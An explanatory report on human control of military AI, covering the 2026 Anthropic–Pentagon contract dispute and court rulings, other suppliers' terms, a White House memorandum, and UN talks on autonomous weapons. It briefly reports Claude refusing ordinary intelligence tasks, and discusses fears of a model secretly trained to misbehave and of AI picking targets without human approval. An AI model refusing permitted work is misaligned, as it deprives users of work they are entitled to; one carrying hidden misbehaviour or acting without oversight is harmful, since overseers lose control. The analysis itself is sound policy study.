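The Senate draft contains a similar command, and National Law Review lists "operational test authority" among its powers. The organisation responsible for getting drones to the troops quickly would then also run the tests that could hold them back. Its crews should take part because they would know best how the drones behave in the field. But someone whose career doesn't depend on delivering the drones on time should decide whether 299 successes and one awkward flight amount to a pass.

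## Can the company that supplies the AI insist on human control?

A company that builds an AI model may decide that the model isn't fit for some military tasks before any army has tested it. In 2026 Anthropic, the maker of Claude, tried to hold the Pentagon to such a decision, and the Pentagon cancelled the company's contracts. Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, gives the fullest public account of these events, and most of the facts in it are undisputed.

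### From a contract clause to a ban

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. That autumn, during talks about a new deployment, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the ones on mass surveillance and lethal autonomous warfare.

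On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. Six days later Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, that the company's limits came from how its models behave and fail. He said the company was not second-guessing the department's expertise in running operations. He also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

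At a meeting with Amodei on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February.

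At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase them out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

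### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. In California, Lin blocked the government's measures that month and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The law in that case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a system. Lin held that openly insisting on a contract term did not fit that definition, and that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon could still buy its AI elsewhere.

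The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation on 25 September, by two votes to one. That designation rests on a broader statute, which, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), covers "any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology, even without malice. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition depends on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that her colleagues had interpreted "manipulate" too broadly.

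The two rulings can coexist, and the Washington majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions. The Pentagon may keep removing Claude and forbid contractors to use it for department work, but the appeals ruling doesn't bar Anthropic from the rest of the government. Neither court had to decide whether a weapon needs human control. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. No settlement appears to be public.

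### What the other companies accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement within hours of the ban. The clause it published lets the Pentagon use OpenAI's models for all lawful purposes, but bars it from using them to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. This restriction is weaker than it seems, because Directive 3000.09 doesn't require a person to approve each attack and the Pentagon can rewrite its own policy.

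OpenAI also said that its models would run only in the cloud, never on weapons, and that it would keep operating its own safety software. In a leaked internal memo about his rival, written the day his company lost the customer, Amodei called the agreement's "safety layer" "safety theater". He was only partly right. Keeping a model off the drone prevents it from choosing targets after the drone loses its link, but does much less to constrain a model at headquarters that picks targets and sends drones to them.

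Axios reported that Elon Musk's xAI accepted "all lawful use" on classified systems in February. In April The Information reported that Google had agreed to "any lawful government purpose". Google's contract reportedly says that its AI is not intended for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but gives the company no right to veto lawful operations, so Google could object if the Pentagon ignored the sentence on oversight but couldn't stop the Pentagon from doing so. Until February 2025, Google had a public pledge not to build AI for weapons. Neither company appears to have published its contract.

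### Contracts, refusals and technical limits

A supplier can limit how its model is used through contract terms, training that makes the model refuse certain requests, or technical restrictions on where and how it runs. All three work less well on a classified network, where the supplier usually can't see what its customer is doing.

| Limit | What it can prevent | What the supplier sees on a classified network | Main weakness |
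|---|---|---|---|
| Contract terms | Nothing directly; a breach gives grounds to object or leave | Only what the customer reports | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Trained refusals | Requests that the model recognises as forbidden | Nothing, unless the customer passes on complaints | The model may refuse lawful work and miss forbidden work |
| Technical restrictions | Some uses altogether, such as running on a drone | Depends on the arrangement; for Claude, nothing | The customer has to agree to them |

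Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, includes software that gives each prompt a risk score. Anthropic can't see the scores, and the software can't block anything. The US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot read the Pentagon's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. To change how Claude behaves there, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before anyone uses it. Anthropic's two limits therefore depended on the Pentagon's promises to follow them, and Anthropic could not check whether it did.

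The wording of such a promise matters too. "Lethal autonomous warfare" plainly covers a weapon that nobody supervises, but it is less clear whether the phrase covers the example drone in veto mode.

Trained refusals caused the Pentagon more trouble in practice. The appeals court's record, as PJ Media describes it, includes cases where Claude refused to help with threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted messages describing violence. These are ordinary intelligence tasks. But a request that bypasses human control may look harmless. If a program sends Claude a picture and asks whether the vehicle in it is armoured, Claude can't tell whether the answer will go to an operator or straight to a drone. Trained refusals are a poor way to enforce human control because whether a person approves the attack depends on the rest of the system, which the model may never see.

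### The White House's rule

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum of 5 June, requires agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can prevent the use of an AI system that American forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. Under the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), a company could do any of these things with prior approval, but the memorandum's wording could mean that approval can permit only modifications.

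The difference affects safety software like OpenAI's. A filter that a supplier runs in the cloud can block a request during an operation, so it "prevents use". The filter might still be allowed if the government approved it in the contract. Claude Gov seems to have met the rule already, because Anthropic couldn't access it.

The memorandum also tells agencies to end contracts, as far as the law permits, with companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" inconsistent with its policies, including contracts where the company is only a subcontractor. Breaking Defense reads the provision as aimed at any company that tries to restrict how the government uses its AI. The White House probably wanted this, but the text is narrower. It bars suppliers from having the *ability* to interfere, and a contract term they cannot enforce does not give them that ability.

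Agency heads may grant waivers of up to a year for needs such as urgent operations or testing, and must report each one to two presidential advisers within 30 days. According to Breaking Defense, this could allow the National Security Agency to keep using Claude Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Officials seem unlikely to have seriously feared sabotage by a company whose latest model they were running at the NSA.

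The rule is sensible for weapons. A supplier's executive should not be able to switch off a ship's defences, or to stop the example drone when its operator cannot. But barring suppliers from stopping a system does not ensure that its operator can stop it. The memorandum leaves the armed forces to work out what controls each system needs.

### Who decides on lawful force?

AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in the Washington case, argues that a company cannot become embedded in military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president who misuses force, but not a chief executive. This argument is convincing for individual operations. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could telephone them for an exception to one of the limits. Nobody with only seconds to judge a target could stop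 to make such a call, though Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any other role in operational decisions.

The argument doesn't show that a company has to sell. If one supplier declines a task and the government can buy from another, elected officials keep their authority, and Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other vendors. His case would be stronger if no rival model were good enough, or if replacing Claude took so long that troops went without something they needed. The remedy is to avoid depending on one supplier. CFR's *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rapid onboarding of several rivals as the memorandum's hedge against this dependence.

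"Any lawful use" also leaves many decisions to the department where there are few laws. Congress has not yet decided when a person must control a weapon, so in practice the limit is often a Pentagon policy that the defence secretary can change. The Senate committee's draft defence bill would require human supervision by law and, as Liang reports, forbid the use of AI for any decision to launch a nuclear weapon. Such a law would answer AFPI's objection better than Anthropic's terms could, because it would bind every supplier and voters could hold the legislators who passed it to account.

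The government also argues that a supplier could fail troops in combat. On 17 March Michael told the California court that Anthropic was "reasonably likely" to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. He dropped the claim in his next declaration, a week later, and government lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access was not the department's "true concern". They worried instead that Anthropic might secretly train a future model to misbehave.

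Tests can't rule that out, because a few hundred clean trials would probably miss a rare fault. But this is true of any company's model, and the government conceded that Claude was inherently no riskier than other "black box" AI. Open refusals are the more realistic danger. An analyst loses time when the software won't process an intercepted threat. That is a good reason to test for refusals or buy a different model, but it doesn't justify forbidding a contractor to use Claude for work unrelated to the armed forces.

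### What the maker knows

Anthropic's claim that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons deserves some weight. Suppliers usually exaggerate what their products can do, but Anthropic put a $200 million agreement at risk by making this claim, and later estimated that the full ban would cost it billions of dollars in 2026. The Pentagon accused it of seeking publicity, which may be partly true, but that wouldn't make the warning false. Anthropic also trained the model and has seen where it fails, so it has evidence that its customers lack.

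Anthropic cannot see how Claude is used on the classified network, including which sensors feed it, what the prompts contain and how often an operator corrects it. If the Pentagon's testers measured how often Claude mistook an ambulance for a fighting vehicle under realistic conditions, their results should count for more than Anthropic's general opinion. The reliability argument therefore supports a limit that lasts until Claude meets an agreed standard in independent tests. Amodei's public statement is compatible with such a limit, since his objection was about what "today's technology" can do safely.

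The argument is much weaker for surveillance. Anthropic did warn that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended, which is a point about reliability. Its broader objection was that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This may well be right, but it is a judgement about law and politics, where an AI company has no special expertise. Anthropic can still refuse to take part on grounds of conscience.

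The two limits may have had little effect on the Pentagon's immediate plans. The department said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. The dispute was over who could decide to allow those uses later.

Even if the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's terms, it could have built autonomous drones with other software. A drone can recognise vehicles with a small vision program that does not involve a language model. A limit on fully autonomous weapons also would not have affected the target lists of the Iran war, because people approved the strikes. A supplier that wanted such approvals to be a real check would have to negotiate over how people review targets. Neither Anthropic's two limits nor its rivals' reported clauses on weapons cover this.

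## What have states agreed about human control of weapons?

A supplier's terms bind only its customers, but a treaty could set the same rules for every army whose government joined it. Since 2014 states have discussed such rules in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. This 1980 treaty restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately, and its protocols cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, among others. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, Israel and Ukraine. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

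An expert group open to all the parties does the detailed work. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the parties decided to create the group in 2016, after three rounds of informal meetings. In 2023 they gave it three years to agree on elements of an "instrument", without deciding in advance what kind it would be. An instrument might be a treaty or a list of voluntary guidelines, so governments that oppose a treaty could work on the text without committing to one.

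### What the December draft asked for

The group's draft of 18 December 2025, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". (The initials stand for the group's official name and for "lethal autonomous weapons systems".) Under this draft, people need such judgement and control to ensure that they use autonomous weapons lawfully. States "should" provide it through measures that include these:

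- The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command, in which a person assesses what the law requires and gives due regard to ethics.
- Those responsible can anticipate and control its effects, for instance by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
- The software cannot significantly change the mission without a person, even if it learns during the flight.
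- People can deactivate the weapon in time, "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself.
- The weapon stays inside a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

The draft contains no numbers, so the example drone could meet the second item under either its 30-minute or its two-minute authorisation, as long as its commander could anticipate the effects. Commanders would find that much harder to show for the longer flight, so the item does impose some constraint, but each state would judge its own compliance.

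Because of the words "and/or", a drone with a self-destruct timer and no abort control would satisfy the fourth item, even though nobody could call it off if a crewman raised his hands. Under the draft, therefore, control can be meaningful without recall, as some have argued.

Human Rights Watch objected that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. It wanted an explicit ban on weapons that inherently lack human control, because the draft required states to ensure control but did not clearly forbid weapons without it. It also wanted a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

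### What disappeared by September

An earlier draft had asked states to make a weapon's effects "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to those responsible for using it. The December draft left this out, and Human Rights Watch asked for it to be restored. By July 2026 a similar requirement had returned. On 3 September the chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, told delegates that he had clarified the wording because some of them did not accept these words as agreed legal terms (automatic transcript in United Nations, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies*, 2026). The final report, which the group adopted the next day, does not include the requirement.

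Governments had an arguable reason to resist "explainable". A neural network may recognise tanks very reliably without anyone being able to explain how, and a strict requirement for explanations could exclude the most accurate software. Dropping the other three terms is harder to justify. A commander who doesn't know how often a weapon fails can't judge whether using it is a reasonable precaution, and investigators need records to establish what happened.

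The table follows this and other safeguards through the drafts. Its last column relies on statements that Brazil, France, Ireland, Norway, Cuba and the ICRC made a few days after the report's adoption. The statements are taken from the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, which is also an automatic transcript.

| Safeguard | December 2025 draft | July 2026 draft | Final report, September 2026 |
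|---|---|---|---|
| Predictability, reliability and traceability | Missing | Included | Missing |
| A person must authorise significant changes to the mission | Included | Included | Missing |
| Review after significant modifications | Included | Included | Missing |
| Regard for ethics | Included | Included | Missing |
| Specific ban on use if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects | Included | Included | Missing |
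| Ban on autonomous weapons that target people | Missing | Missing | Missing |

The rule on changing the mission seems to have remained in the text until the last afternoon, because Türkiye was still putting its interpretation of that paragraph on record then. The chair then stopped the clock, a diplomatic device that lets talks continue past a deadline, and the group met again in the evening. Austria later said that a few delegations, which it did not name, had brought changes "at last minute", some of them fundamental. The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the director of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots accused the United States, Russia and their allies of trying to weaken the text.

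On 3 September the chair removed another paragraph, which would have told states not to make, acquire or transfer autonomous weapons that cannot comply with the law, except in small numbers for training and for developing countermeasures. Acheson (2026), in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns*, reports that observers disliked the exception, which the chair had borrowed from the treaty banning cluster munitions. He cut the whole paragraph because some states thought "shall" sounded like a treaty, while "should" might weaken duties they already had. This problem arises because the text is deliberately neither binding nor voluntary.

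The final report still records agreement among all 128 parties that the use of autonomous weapons requires control and human judgment, that people should be able to understand a weapon's expected effects, and that nobody can transfer accountability to a machine. Brazil described the measures on control as a "baseline". The ICRC said the report restated general principles without giving developers and armies the specific operational guidance they need. Delegations also disagreed about whether the report preserved the two-tier approach, which bans some autonomous weapons and regulates the rest. France said it did, while Cuba listed that approach among the losses.

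### What counts, and who controls

States also agreed on a working definition, after a decade of failing to do so. Before the report's adoption, the chair explained how the group understood the definition, and his explanation is in the United Nations transcript. The definition depends on what a weapon can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A drone that can find and attack vehicles by itself therefore seems to count even when its unit uses approval mode.

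The chair also distinguished between a specific group of targets that people have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the weapon chooses. The definition covers only weapons that choose within a class. Directive 3000.09 makes almost the same distinction, and the case of the scattered tank formation is equally unclear under both.

Stop Killer Robots cites reported harm from military AI in Gaza and Iran as a reason for urgency in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026). But a treaty built on this definition would not cover software that only proposes targets, such as Lavender.

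During the last session the group also replaced "human judgement and control" with "control and human judgment". In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgment". Otherwise a government might claim that software enforcing a boundary on a map provides the control. United Nations records show that Greece preferred the old order but accepted the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Italy added that they may do so "directly or indirectly", wording that would presumably cover a commander who sets limits before launch and cannot intervene afterwards.

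The United States had opposed treating the older phrase as a single standard. It argued that the phrase was itself new, that the law of war did not require it, and that states interpreted it differently, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. On the last day, Türkiye stated for the record that the new phrase sets no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant direct control. This is one state's interpretation, but the wording gives it some support by presenting control and judgment as ways to comply with the law. The text does little to address the objection that it is wrong in itself for a machine to decide to kill. Stop Killer Robots complained in August that, by focusing on legal compliance, the discussions risked playing down the broader importance of human control.

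### The ICRC's two-part proposal

The ICRC wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects their users cannot adequately predict, bans those that target people, and restricts the rest. Its proposed wording for the ban on targeting people forbids any autonomous weapon that is "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines defines those mines in nearly the same words.

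The ICRC gives two reasons for the second ban besides the risk to civilians and surrendering soldiers. Police and security forces might adopt these weapons, although human rights law lets them use force only as a last resort. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire or modify them. Both risks are reasons to stop such weapons from being made at all, because rules about how a lawful army uses them would not apply to a criminal gang.

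For the remaining weapons, the ICRC would allow attacks only on "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. A civilian bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops and stops being one once they get off. A person might know that they have got off, but a drone whose target profile describes the bus will attack it whether or not troops are aboard. This problem rarely, if ever, arises with a tank. The July draft no longer contained this restriction on targets.

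The example drone could still hunt armoured vehicles under these rules, subject to limits on its area and duration. The rules would restrict some armies more than others. Irregular forces often travel in ordinary pickup trucks, which are military objectives only because of how they are used, so an army fighting them could not send autonomous weapons after the trucks. It could still attack them with a drone whose operator chose each target. This restriction seems reasonable because civilians also drive such trucks, but it helps explain why armed forces might resist rules that look modest.

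### The arguments over a treaty

Austria argues that without common rules each state will interpret the law of war in its own way. Brazil, Ireland and Norway have led the push for negotiations, and at the September session Brazil spoke for 47 states that wanted them. Norway accepts that the final report has clear shortcomings but says negotiators can resolve them. Norway would combine binding rules with practical guidelines. Mexico, New Zealand and many others also said another round of discussion was no longer enough.

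Russia told the September meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully to autonomous weapons and that it saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions. It claimed these weapons could significantly reduce the harm of war. It called human control an important safeguard, but said each state should decide what form that control takes.

The United States welcomed the definition and the paragraphs on human judgment, and asked for several more years to work out how existing rules apply and when states should review modified weapons. It proposed legal and technical subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice. Israel stressed that the report left open what form an agreement would take. India worried about stigmatising new technology and said that states face different "security realities".

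Existing law forbids much of what campaigners fear, including weapons that cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers. A new treaty could also set definitions that technology soon makes obsolete. But existing law does not specify how much time may pass between a decision to attack and a drone strike, or who must approve a software change, and states review their own weapons in secret. Russia's position would leave these questions to the governments that benefit from lenient answers. The American proposal could produce better answers if participating states were willing to disclose how their weapons work. Five or six more years of voluntary exchanges would also let armies deploy the weapons before rules are agreed and then describe the results as normal practice.

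China's position is less clear. In September it supported the "continuous development of rules" and a new mandate that everyone could accept, but didn't say whether the rules should be binding. In a 2022 working paper it had proposed banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. A weapon had to have several features to count as unacceptable, and one was that nobody could terminate it once started. The ban would therefore not cover a weapon with a working off switch, so China could support the ban without giving up much.

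Ukraine did not speak in the September debate, and it abstained when the UN General Assembly voted on autonomous weapons in December 2024. It may be cautious because a strict rule on human control could affect the target-lock drones its soldiers use every day. But it also has reason to want limits on the weapons Russia can send into its cities.

Singapore objected that a treaty would hardly be effective if the main developers of autonomous weapons refused to join it. The landmine treaty offers evidence on both sides. The United States, Russia and China never joined, yet the treaty helped make anti-personnel mines much less common for two decades. But in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states, all worried about Russia, decided to leave it.

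### The November decision

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. The ICRC had called on states to draft binding rules within a year, and the UN secretary-general and Pope Leo supported that call. On the first day, Russia held up the meeting by objecting to the agenda. The United States then proposed five years of talks on non-binding guidelines, according to NPR. A compromise emerged at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November.

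The expert group has a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. Anews reports that the group will keep developing an instrument on how to apply international humanitarian law to autonomous weapons and implement it, along with other possible measures. In 2028 it is to recommend whether the result should be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this outcome a "significant achievement" and said the path to a binding agreement remained open, while the ICRC regretted a missed opportunity.

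As reported, the group's main task is to explain how existing law applies. The United States asked for this in September, and the mandate suits it better than it suits the ICRC. A ban on weapons that target people would go beyond existing law, so an opponent could argue that it falls outside the main task, and supporters would have to bring it in under "other possible measures". The consensus rule still applies, so any state can block a binding protocol in 2028, as it could have done this year.

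The outcome keeps the United States, Russia and China in the same talks and leaves open the option of using the September text. But the parties could not agree to formally review the convention and its existing protocols, which is the conference's ordinary task. Stop Killer Robots also complained that the parties held many discussions without observers, which makes it harder to establish who blocked what.

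### Other routes

The UN General Assembly votes by majority, so no single state can block a resolution. In December 2023 it adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with 11 abstentions. Further resolutions passed by 166 to 3 in 2024 and 164 to 6 in 2025, when the United States, which had supported the first two, voted against. In October 2026, 163 states in the Assembly's disarmament committee backed a call to negotiate an instrument. These resolutions are not legally binding, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations itself, as it did for the treaty banning nuclear weapons.

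The convention also lets a majority of its parties start negotiations. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots explains, any party can propose a new protocol, and a conference must follow if a majority agrees. That requires 65 of the 128 parties. By August, 66 had said they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the expert group's text. That majority may not hold, because a government that supports talks by consensus might not vote to start them over American and Russian objections. South Africa, which wants negotiations, warned in September against moving them outside the convention.

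The United States has also promoted a voluntary Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in February 2023 and revised that November. It covers military AI in general, including decision-support systems. States that endorse it pledge to keep military AI within a responsible human chain of command, test it, train its users to avoid automation bias, and be able to deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. It has no inspections or penalties. By late 2024, 58 states had endorsed it, but Russia and China had not. It is uncertain how much the declaration still matters to the US government, since the United States declined to sign a comparable statement at a summit in Spain in February 2026.

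### Nuclear weapons

The declaration's first version asked states to keep human control over every action critical to informing and carrying out a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version does not. The United States, Britain and France had already committed to this in a joint paper in 2022, and that political commitment still stands. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". Russia did not join either statement.

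The 2022 undertaking is broader than the 2024 statement because it also covers the information that reaches the decision-maker. If a president launched missiles because software had mistaken a satellite reading for an attack, the launch would still meet the 2024 statement's requirement that a person make the decision. In 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a satellite warning of American missiles was false and reported it as a malfunction. Only the 2022 undertaking clearly calls for keeping a person in a role like his.

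Neither statement is legally binding or includes a way to verify compliance. In its defence act for fiscal 2025, the US Congress made it policy to require positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The Senate committee's draft ban on using AI for launch decisions would go further if it became law.
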